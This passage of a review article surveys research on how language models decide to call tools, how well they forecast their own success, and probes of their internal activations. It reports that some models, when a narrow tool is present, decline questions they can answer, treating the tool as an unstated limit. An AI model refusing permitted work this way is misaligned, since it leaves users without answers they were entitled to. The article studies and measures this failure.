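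| | Easy: accuracy without → with tool | Easy: calls per question | Hard: accuracy without → with tool | Hard: calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models | 93.2% → 86.4% | 0.53 | 16.4% → 46.0% | 0.58 |
| Four models with reinforcement learning on tool use | 93.2% → 89.9% | 1.42 | 18.3% → 29.1% | 1.57 |
| Six general open-weight models | 95.8% → 81.3% | 0.86 | 14.1% → 15.6% | 0.93 |

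The paper's headline figure of 0.93 calls per easy question is the mean of the three group averages. Giving each model equal weight lowers it to 0.87. The two call rates in each row are more informative. They are nearly the same, whereas models that called according to need would call much more often on problems they usually get wrong than on those they usually get right.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. Most of the open-weight group's loss on easy problems came from two Llama models. The smaller, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 88.6% to 39.4% on easy problems and also got worse on hard ones. The four Qwen models in the group lost only 2.5 points on average. SimpleTIR-7B gained 7 points on easy problems. Its training had filtered out attempts containing turns that accomplished nothing.

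Claude Haiku 4.5 also gained on the easy problems, but its result is hard to trust. Only 360 of the 1,319 problems counted as easy for it, and its scores imply an unaided accuracy of about 36% on the whole test. A fault in the test is a more likely explanation than a lack of ability, since the far smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 77%.

The method exaggerates both the losses and the gains, because Zeng and colleagues sorted problems by their unaided scores and then used the same scores as the baseline. Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time. The problem lands in the easy group only if the model gets at least half its answers right in the unaided run, so its average score there will be 61%. In the hard group, its average will be 31%. A second run without the tool would average 50% in both cases, which would look like a loss of 11 points on easy problems and a gain of 19 on hard ones.

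Luck in the sorting raises the easy group's total score by as much as it lowers the hard group's. Nearly every model had over 1,000 easy problems and fewer than 230 hard ones, so the distortion per problem is small in the easy group and can be large in the hard one. GLM-4.6, for instance, gained 28 points on hard problems while making only 0.10 calls per problem, so calls can explain at most 10 of those points. Even if luck produced the whole 28-point gain, it would explain only 2.7 of the 5 points the model lost on easy problems.

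The score on the whole test avoids this distortion because it involves no sorting. Recombining the two groups gives that score for 15 of the 16 models, and all but SimpleTIR-7B and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with the interpreter than without it. The losses ranged from about one point for Qwen2.5-32B to 43 for Llama-3.2-3B, and GPT-5.2 fell from 95.3% to 91.5%. The interpreter therefore does hurt performance on easy problems, though some of the smaller gains on hard problems may not be real.

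Results on 60 competition problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are less reliable. The six leading models lost 24 points on problems they could usually solve, but those groups contained 13 to 50 problems each, and the sorting effect is much stronger when the groups are closer in size.

Zeng and colleagues also ran a more precise version of the experiment, in which they drew 1,024 unaided answers to each GSM8K and AIME problem and grouped the problems into 11 bands of unaided accuracy. The number of calls did not fall consistently as accuracy rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on problems it got right more than 90% of the time. On problems it got right less than 20% of the time, it often made no call, and the same was true of Gemini 3.

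The interpreter helped Qwen3-8B most where the model's unaided accuracy was between 0.2 and 0.4, and made its results worse above about 0.8. For Qwen2.5-32B, the interpreter began to do harm at about 0.7. Three weaker models did worse with the interpreter at every level of unaided accuracy, so their best policy was never to use it.

Call rates vary with the set-up. Qwen3-8B made 0.56 calls per easy problem in the first experiment, about a quarter of its rate in the second, although nearly all the problems were the same. The lack of a clear link between calls and unaided accuracy is a more reliable result than any particular rate.

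Zeng and colleagues conclude that models underestimate what they know, and call this a "knowledge epistemic illusion". Their data fit that explanation but don't establish it. A model could estimate its knowledge accurately and still call the interpreter out of habit. Similarly, changing a generation rule changed how often Toolformer called tools, while its knowledge stayed the same.

They also used BFCL's irrelevance test to measure a second kind of overuse, calling a tool when none of those available suits the request. Such a call cannot help, whereas a needless calculation can still return the right number. The leading models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time on average, and the open-weight models 62.5%.

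### Too many calls in one subject, too few in another

Cheng and colleagues measured both overuse and underuse of tools in four small open-weight models. They gave each model 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and the 817 TruthfulQA questions with a search tool. They counted a call as needless if the model had answered correctly in all ten runs without the tool, and a direct answer as a missed call if the model had failed in any of those runs.

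In the table, the first three percentages are shares of all questions. The last two, calculated from the paper's counts, show how often each model called a tool when it needed one and when it didn't.

| | Needless calls | Missed calls | Total mismatch | Call rate when needed | Call rate when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 41.7% | 76% | 45% |
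| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 26.5% | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 38.5% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 54.0% | 25% | 31% |
| **TruthfulQA** | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 17.9% | 31.1% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1% | 18.7% | 41.8% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 15.9% | 30.8% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% | 20.1% | 32.8% | 26% | 17% |

Qwen3-8B mostly overused the calculator on arithmetic, but on TruthfulQA it skipped necessary searches more often than it made unnecessary ones. Qwen3-4B did the reverse. Making either model more or less willing to call tools in general would therefore reduce its errors in one subject and increase them in the other. But each subject also used a different tool, so the reversal may reflect different habits with calculators and search engines as well as different knowledge.

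The last two columns show that in seven of the eight rows, the model called the tool more often when it needed it, though often not by much. The exception is Llama-3.2-3B on arithmetic, which used the calculator more often on problems it could reliably solve than on those it couldn't.

A model that never called a tool would have a mismatch rate equal to the share of questions that need one. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, that share was 14%, while the model's actual mismatch rate was 41.7%. Never calling would have produced fewer mismatches in seven of the eight rows, all except Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic. That doesn't make never calling the better policy, because the mismatch rate counts every error equally. If a calculator nearly always gives the right answer, a missed call on a hard multiplication does far more harm than a needless call on a simple sum.

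The strict criterion also makes the models look more prone to underuse and less prone to overuse than a looser one would. A problem that the model solves 95% of the time has a 40% chance of counting as one that needs a tool, in which case a direct answer counts as a missed call. Under a looser criterion, some of the missed calls in the table would count as correct decisions, and some of the correct calls would count as needless.

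When Cheng and colleagues told models to say whether they needed a tool before answering, the models changed their calling decisions on 18–49% of the arithmetic problems and 21–35% of the TruthfulQA questions. Benchmarks like Huang and colleagues', which ask about need directly, may therefore not predict what a model does when a user just gives it a task. Probes of the models' internal activity suggest that the mismatch arises mostly between recognising the need and acting on it.

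### Withheld answers

Needless calls may not explain all the harm that tools do on easy questions. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 made about one call per ten easy GSM8K problems, yet its accuracy on them fell by 4.3 points. If calls caused the whole loss, at least four in ten of the answers that involved a call must have been wrong, which seems high for school-level problems and a working interpreter.

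Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, tested whether the mere presence of a tool can stop a model from answering. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, each with a single tool. In each pair, one question needs the tool, and the other is easy to answer from memory but can't be answered with the tool. With a currency converter, for example, the first question might be how much 100 US dollars is in euros, and the second might be what the euro's currency code is.

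Without the tool, six models together answered 98.2% of the second kind correctly. When they had the tool and no instruction to use or avoid it, they answered 63.5% correctly.

| | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool present | Called the tool | Correct, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
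| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Flash-Lite failed on 76.6% of the questions but called the tool on only 7.8%, so on at least 68.8% it neither called the tool nor gave a correct answer. On one question, it correctly named the anemometer when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when a weather tool was available. Llama, by contrast, called the tool on 76% of the questions, and those calls may account for much of its loss.

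Withholding an answer is a separate error from overuse and underuse. The model doesn't need the tool and usually doesn't call it, but it still fails to give an answer it knows. BFCL's irrelevance test would miss this failure. Flash-Lite made no call on 92% of these questions, which would be a very good score on that test.

Losses were largest when the tool's function was close to the question. The median model answered 37% of questions about indefinite integrals when it had a tool for definite ones, compared with 91% of questions about measurement when it had a unit converter. In every subject, though, at least one model answered all 50 questions correctly, so the effect is avoidable even when a model has tools.

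When the conversation already included a successful call, models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool became available, but lost 232 others they had kept until then. Each question ran only once per condition, so some of these changes are probably due to chance. A Gemini model graded all the answers, including those from the three Gemini models, though each question had a single checkable answer.

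The last column of the table shows the effect of adding four sentences to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The model was told that tools are optional and do not limit which questions it may answer, and that it should answer directly when the tool is unsuitable. Correct answers rose from 63.5% to 88.0% across the six models. Since this reminder restored so many correct answers, the models had probably treated the narrow tool as a limit on which questions they should answer. Some developers do want a weather assistant to refuse other questions, but these prompts did not include that instruction.

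The instruction made some models less accurate on the questions that did need a tool. GPT-OSS 20B used the tool on 72.4% of them, down from 94.4%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%, although it used the tool as often as before. Llama's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, which raised the average over the six models. The same four sentences corrected one model's error and introduced a new one in another, so a developer would have to test such an instruction on the particular model, with questions that need a tool and questions that don't.

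## What models predict about their own success before and during a task

Zeng and colleagues attributed needless tool calls to models underestimating what they know. But when researchers ask models directly how likely they are to succeed, the models usually overestimate their chances.

A model can state its confidence before, during or after an attempt at a task. Before the attempt, it has only the task and whatever it knows about its own abilities. During the attempt, it can also consider how the work is going. At either point, its confidence can lead it to call a tool or hand the task over. Once it has finished, it is too late to get help with that attempt, but the model can inspect its answer and use its confidence to decide whether to submit it or start again.

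### Forecasts before coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 Python tasks. Each model read a task and gave the probability that it would solve it in one attempt, then attempted the task in a separate conversation. A model that reasons before replying could have solved the task before giving its forecast, so the researchers used only models that don't reason first or that let them switch the reasoning off.

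Every model overestimated its success rate, although the prompt had warned that a failure could have severe consequences. Most still did better than chance at ranking the tasks they would complete above those they would fail, which AUROC measures. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC tended to improve. The Llama and GPT families showed neither trend, but several of their models had a higher AUROC than most of the Claude models.

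### Nine contracts in a row

In a second experiment, the model played a contractor who received nine job offers in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. Before accepting or declining each one, it stated its probability of success. If it accepted, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in its context, and it had instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

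Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the contracts were solvable. A model would break even by accepting every contract or by declining every contract, while a model that perfectly predicted its own success would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

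| Over the nine contracts | GPT 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Improves slightly | Does not improve |
| Average forecast | Hardly changes | Falls somewhat, but stays too high |
| Share of contracts accepted | Hardly changes | Falls to about 50% by the fifth contract |
| Profit per contract | Stays near zero | Rises |

Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at distinguishing the tasks it could complete from those it couldn't. Suppose a model gains a dollar for each contract it completes and loses a dollar for each one it fails. It can complete 70% of the contracts in the half it is more confident about and 30% of the rest. If it accepts every contract, it breaks even. If it accepts only the more confident half, it gains a dollar on 35% of all contracts and loses one on 15%, for an average profit of 20 cents per contract offered. The profit comes entirely from raising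 the cut-off for accepting a contract, since the model ranks the tasks the same way in both cases.

The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also became much more profitable, mainly by declining more contracts. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even on the ninth contract.

These contracts don't test whether a model knows its own particular strengths. Either all the models could solve a given task or none could, so a model could choose perfectly just by recognising which tasks are hard for models in general.

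### Reasonable choices from inflated estimates

If a model's probability of success is p, accepting a contract earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average. A model maximizing average profit should accept whenever p is above 0.5, and a more cautious one should require a higher p. Barkan and colleagues found the cut-off that best fitted each model's decisions at each level of accumulated profit. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions and implied that every model was risk-averse. For example, a cut-off of 0.8 at zero profit would mean that the model gave losing a dollar four times as much weight as gaining one.

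Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' choices were approximately rational given their stated probabilities, and that the models did badly because those probabilities were too high.

However, the test for rationality is fairly easy to pass. The researchers fitted the cut-offs to decisions the models had already made, so a model that accepted nearly everything would fit a low cut-off almost perfectly. They also checked that each model's implied utility rose with its profit, but their formula guarantees this for any cut-off between 0 and 100%. The models wrote the probability and the decision in the same reply, which may have made the two more likely to agree. Cheng and colleagues found that asking models to state their need for a tool changed many of their decisions about calling it.

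*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tests delegation without relying on stated confidence. For its "Delegate Game", the paper measured each model's uncertainty beforehand, from its token probabilities or from whether it had answered correctly. For most models, this uncertainty helped predict the choice to delegate, even after controls for superficial features of the questions. The paper calls the models' metacognitive abilities "quite limited and context-dependent", but its results make it less likely that the link between confidence and choice comes only from the format of the reply.

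An overconfident model that follows its own estimate will call a tool or delegate too rarely. With the earlier threshold of 0.93, a model that overestimates its accuracy by 0.20 would do so only when its true accuracy was below 0.73.

Caution can offset part of this error, as it did for Sonnet 3.5. The error also shrinks if the model overestimates its accuracy with the tool, because the rule depends on the difference between its accuracy with and without the tool. But if the tool gives 0.98 accuracy, the model can overestimate that accuracy by at most 0.02.

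Overconfidence can't explain the needless calls in the previous section, because it would lead models to make fewer calls. Habit seems a more likely explanation, though models may be less confident about school arithmetic than about programming.

### Forecasts during a long task

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether forecasts improve as a model works. Ten OpenAI and Claude models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which involves fixing a reported problem in an existing codebase. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated their chance of eventual success after each one.

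Most models' estimates did not become more accurate, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early on as they quickly became confident on the tasks they would solve, then fell below its starting value as their confidence gradually rose on the tasks they would fail. Most of the OpenAI models got better at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Several Sonnet models improved sharply when asked to review their work after submitting it.

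*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts made before, during and after attempts at 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. A separate instance of the same model made each forecast. Before the attempt, it could read the code but not run or change it. During the attempt, it saw the work so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In a fourth condition, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before judging it. Each cell in the table gives the average forecast, followed by the AUROC.

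| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| Halfway | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| Three-quarters of the way | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After, looking for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

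GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts before the task were less accurate than predicting 35%, its actual success rate, for every task. That constant prediction would have had a Brier score of 0.23, whereas the model's forecasts scored 0.33.

Confidence fell during the attempts, but for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 it fell by similar amounts whether or not the attempt would succeed. A rule that stopped attempts when confidence dropped would have ended many successful attempts as well as failing ones. Claude's average forecast fell to 17%, below its true success rate, while a separate instance that saw only the finished patches estimated a 61% chance of success.

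Forecasts made before the attempt had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary reviews of the finished patch for all three models. In one case, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the solution needed an exact setting name that it could not confirm. The reviewer saw a plausible patch and gave 82%, but the patch failed. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, though, the differences could be due to chance. Seeing the patch brought no clear improvement in judgment, but these results don't establish that it made judgment worse.

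The instruction to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but in GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered confidence by about the same amount for good and bad patches. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling the confidence scores from that model's ordinary reviews gave much better calibration, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30. However, rescaling can't improve how well the scores rank good patches above bad ones. In the other two models, confidence fell more on bad patches, which is more useful, but this difference too could be due to chance.

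On research questions, by contrast, models' stated confidence predicted success much better at the final step than earlier. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight models answered difficult questions by searching the web and gave a confidence score at every step. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure calculated from token probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60. At 90% of the way, all the measures were still below 0.70, but at the final step stated confidence reached 0.85.

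Li and colleagues attribute the late rise to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, 87% of attempts contained at least one detected change of direction, and the average was 8.5. One agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, but these early scores referred to searches it later abandoned. Its confidence rose to 85% when it opened the right person's page.

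Across all the models and question sets, an agent's confidence before its last change of direction had almost no relation to the outcome, while its confidence five steps after the change had a moderate one. This comparison alone can't show that changing direction caused the difference, because the later steps are also nearer the end, when the agent may already have found the answer. In the researchers' tests, letting attempts finish and restarting those with low final confidence worked better than interrupting them partway.

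Final confidence was much more informative here than in Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks. One likely reason is that an agent can check a candidate answer against each clue in the question, whereas a patch can look right and still fail tests the agent hasn't seen.

### Training an agent to predict failure

These studies obtained forecasts by prompting alone. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make them. At every step the model writes an action and a number for the chance that the whole attempt will succeed. The training is a form of GRPO with six rollouts per task. Once a rollout ends, every step in it receives the same label Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A step with stated confidence c then earns

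1 − (c − Y)²

This reward is highest on average when the model states its true probability of success. If that probability is 0.3, stating 0.3 earns an average of 0.79, while stating 0.9 earns 0.43. The training also rewards success at the task and correct formatting, and includes a small term to keep the forecasts from all ending up at 0 or 1.

In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, Hathidara tested four versions of the confidence reward. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this came from the model learning that it usually fails, as its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The model also got better at telling successes from failures, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a version trained without the confidence reward. The agent still completed about 20% of its tasks.

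A step may have high confidence because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well or because the attempt is nearly over. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, trained confidence reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.85 in three environments, but a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79 to 0.86. Hathidara therefore also compared attempts at the same task, and looked separately at the first few steps, where position gives almost no information.

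In ALFWorld, most of the gain came from the model recognising sooner which tasks it tends to fail. At the first step, before any feedback, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Before training, in one check that always used the model's most likely output, it predicted exactly a 50% chance of success at this step on all 64 tasks. Training did not reliably improve its ability to tell which attempts at the same task were going badly. The gain could therefore help it decide whether to ask for help at the outset, but not whether to abandon an attempt halfway. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, the model did get better at telling attempts apart in the first three steps, but this gain disappeared over the full episode.

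The practical benefit in ALFWorld was also limited. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks it was most confident about early on, it would succeed on 35–36% of them, no better than the untrained model's 36%. The untrained model could already rank whole tasks well after a few steps. Each ALFWorld version had only one training run. A live test in a third environment, an online shop, was inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded.

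### Newer, larger and reasoning models

Larger models are often less overconfident, but this can be because they succeed more often. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to forecast their success on 100 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each average forecast below is the model's success rate plus its reported overconfidence.

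| | Average forecast | Actual success | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 points |

Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. It is less overconfident than Qwen3.5-9B mainly because it succeeds more often. Its success rate is 31 points higher, while the two models' forecasts differ by 9 points.

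On one task in a harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times. The small model's forecasts therefore reflected its weakness on some tasks but not others. All three models' forecasts were lower on the harder set, but they fell by less than the models' success rates.

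Size does not reliably improve discrimination either. In Li and colleagues' study, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-27B, had a final AUROC of 0.92 on BrowseComp. The largest, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.79 with about 37 times as many parameters.

A strong recent model can still be very overconfident at the limit of its ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After excluding those that were already resolved or badly stated, they had 87 left. The model's forecasts implied it would resolve about 54 of these, but it resolved only 9.

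The way the model chose the conjectures probably widened this gap. If its estimates contain random errors, keeping only the conjectures to which it gave more than a 50% chance will favour those it overrated, so the gap might be smaller on problems chosen by someone else. The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few for a precise estimate, but someone who could make only a few attempts would do better to start with the conjectures the model rated highest.

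Recent models differ in whether they overrate or underrate their own work. *AgentTime* (2026) compared the scores that coding agents gave their finished work with their results on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its work. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. The procedures differed, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored their work in the same turn they did it, and the two newer models did so in a separate turn. All the scores were for completed work, so they don't show whether Opus 5 would also underestimate its performance before starting.

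Training models to reason at length has not clearly made them better at predicting their own success. In Barkan and colleagues' SWE-bench experiment, reasoning models such as o1 and Sonnet 4.5 did no better than the other models, and sometimes worse, on both overconfidence and AUROC. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports similar results elsewhere, including evidence that long reasoning can improve a model's answers while making it harder for the model to judge whether they are right. Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off in their other two experiments, so those experiments can't show whether it helps. A model that could reason about its chances before accepting a contract might choose better.

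## Internal signals of tool need and why actions depart from them

In the previous section, models stated all their forecasts in words. Researchers can also look for a self-estimate in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for every token it reads. If the activations indicate that a question is beyond the model, but the model answers directly anyway, the problem may be how it acts on its self-estimate.

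The usual instrument is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about a question from the activations. To build one for tool need, researchers take four steps:

1. They run the model on a set of questions without tools and label each question 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds.
2. They give the model each question again and record its activations at the last token of the input, before it has written anything.
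3. They fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the label.
4. They test the probe on new questions.

The probe's output is

probability that the model needs a tool = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each, b is a constant and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A weighted sum can do little reasoning of its own, so a successful probe shows that the activations already carry information that predicts failure. It doesn't show that the model uses that information.

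*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* introduced MeCo, apparently the first method to base tool calls on such a signal. MeCo drew on earlier probes for honesty and confidence, but its probe was built differently from the one above, without using the model's own successes and failures. A commercial model generated queries and judged whether each needed a tool, yes or no. The model under study then processed these queries and judgements under two instructions, one meant to elicit strong self-assessment and the other weak. The probe was the main direction in which the model's activations differed between the two.

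The model first writes whether it needs a tool, and MeCo compares the probe's score for that first word with separate cut-offs for "yes" and "no". With a short prompt, this raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the MetaTool benchmark from 58.3% to 74.0%. After the model was fine-tuned on tool decisions, MeCo raised accuracy only from 80.8% to 82.3%. MetaTool uses the same labels for every model, so these results are weak evidence of whether the signal reflects a particular model's ability.

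### What prompting can and can't do

Sun and colleagues built their benchmark, When2Tool, around each model's own limits. It has 18 environments, each with its own simulated tools. Fifteen involve a single step, and three require three steps in which each result feeds into the next step. The environments cover three kinds of self-assessment, at three levels of difficulty.

| What the model has to judge | Easy task | Hard task |
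|---|---|---|
| Whether it can compute the answer | The trace of a 2×2 matrix | The determinant of a 5×5 matrix |
| Whether it has the information | The MD5 hash of "hello", which it may have memorised | A hash made with an invented algorithm |
| Whether it can follow a procedure without slips | Whether two meetings overlap | The first free hour among 15 meetings |

When not told how often to use tools, the six models each made between 2,118 and 4,377 calls on the 2,250 single-step test tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, although it can solve about three-quarters of them without tools.

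Telling Qwen3-4B that tools are expensive and should be used sparingly cut its calls from 2,118 to 484, but its accuracy fell by 18.5 percentage points. For every 100 calls removed, the model lost about 17 correct answers on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones, so the instruction removed calls it needed as well as needless ones. The same instruction reduced the Llama models' calls but slightly raised their accuracy, so some of their usual calls were probably harmful.

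Sun and colleagues also told models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. When this was combined with the instruction to use tools sparingly, Qwen3-14B lost 7 correct answers per 100 saved calls on easy tasks, down from about 15. On hard tasks, it still lost 35 per 100.

Reasoning first lowered the Llama models' accuracy even without any instruction to save tool calls, from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. Both models wrote that they would call a tool, but the 8B model almost never produced a call that the software could run, and the 70B model never did. These failures are weak evidence about the models' self-estimates, because a model that writes that it needs the calculator may have judged the task correctly and failed only at the format.

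### Steering the model with a probe

Sun and colleagues trained probes on 900 single-step tasks, using the activations from all layers together. On the test tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B. For most models, AUROC was lowest on medium tasks, at 0.83 to 0.91. Probes trained on only 90 labelled tasks still reached at least 0.81. Probes on the two Llama models scored 0.93 and 0.94, even though those models' tool calling collapsed when they had to reason first.

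A method called PROBE&PREFILL then uses the probe to influence the model's decision. While the model processes the prompt, the probe estimates the probability that the model needs a tool. If this is below a chosen cut-off, the software begins the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. Raising the cut-off results in fewer tool calls. The probe adds less than a millisecond per task.

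The table shows the results on the single-step tasks with the cut-off at 0.5.

| | Accuracy, default → with probe | Calls, default → with probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% → 88.3% | 2,709 → 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% → 88.5% | 2,118 → 1,309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% → 92.4% | 2,211 → 1,227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% → 90.1% | 2,404 → 1,155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% → 69.7% | 3,708 → 2,381 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% → 88.3% | 4,377 → 2,871 |

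On average, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The instruction to use tools sparingly cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

Without Llama-3.3-70B, the average loss would be 3.1 points, and the probe probably contributed little to that model's gain. As the cut-off rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's calls fell only from 2,976 to 2,804 and its accuracy stayed between 88% and 89%. Which opening sentence it received made little difference, so the gain may have come from having any opening sentence at all. A stricter version, which forces the reply into the format of a call or a direct answer, did control this model's calls, but the model's accuracy was only 56% at a cut-off of 0.5.

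The probe can also correct underuse. On the three-step tasks, Llama-3.1-8B made 35% more calls with the probe than without it, and its accuracy rose from 40.2% to 60.2%. Qwen3-4B made 75% fewer calls on the same tasks, and its accuracy rose from 82.1% to 85.3%. On six sets of factual questions with a search tool, Qwen3-4B made 6% to 56% fewer searches. Its accuracy rose on four sets and fell slightly on two. These last results somewhat overstate the probe's benefit because they use the best cut-off for each set.

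Fine-tuning the model on the same kind of labels did not teach it to skip needless calls. Qwen3-4B made 0.94 calls per task by default, 0.95 after fine-tuning on 900 examples and 1.00 after fine-tuning on 6,000. Its accuracy rose by one or two points.

### Separate signals for need and for action

A successful intervention doesn't show where the unassisted model goes wrong. Cheng and colleagues, who counted needless and missed tool calls in four small models, trained two kinds of probe to find the source of those errors. One predicts whether the model needs the tool, and the other whether the model will call it. They trained a separate probe at each layer for each of the last 20 tokens of the question. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction and suits data where one label is much rarer than the other.

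In most models, the need probes scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers on arithmetic, but in far fewer places on TruthfulQA. The action probes scored above 0.4 almost everywhere on both datasets. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern: its need probes reached 0.4 at 86% of the positions tested on arithmetic and 40% on TruthfulQA, compared with 99% and 90% for its action probes.

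Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree; it is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In some middle layers the need and action directions partly agreed, especially in the Qwen models on arithmetic. At the last token in the late layers, which determine the first token of the reply, the two directions were nearly at right angles. For Llama-3.1-70B, the similarity at the final layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues take this as the reason models so often recognise a need for a tool without calling one.

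The right angle is weaker evidence than it appears, because two probes can have directions at a right angle and still agree on nearly every question. This happens when two activations nearly always rise and fall together, and one probe puts all its weight on the first while the other puts all its weight on the second. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) found similarly low values among three probes for different features of a request, and they warn that this alone does not establish that the features are independent.

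Cheng and colleagues took the more direct approach of following individual questions. For each one, they compared the need label, the need probe's prediction at the last token and layer, and the model's action. When the probe was right but the action was wrong, they attributed the error to the step between recognising a need and acting on it. Such errors were by far the largest group for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on both sets. Many occurred where the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, so they were not confined to borderline questions.

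The researchers then made the models follow the probe through guided decoding, which forces a tool call when the probe predicts a need and blocks one when it doesn't. The first two columns below give the share of held-out questions on which the action didn't match the need. The last column gives the mismatch rate of a model that never calls a tool, calculated from the counts for each full set.

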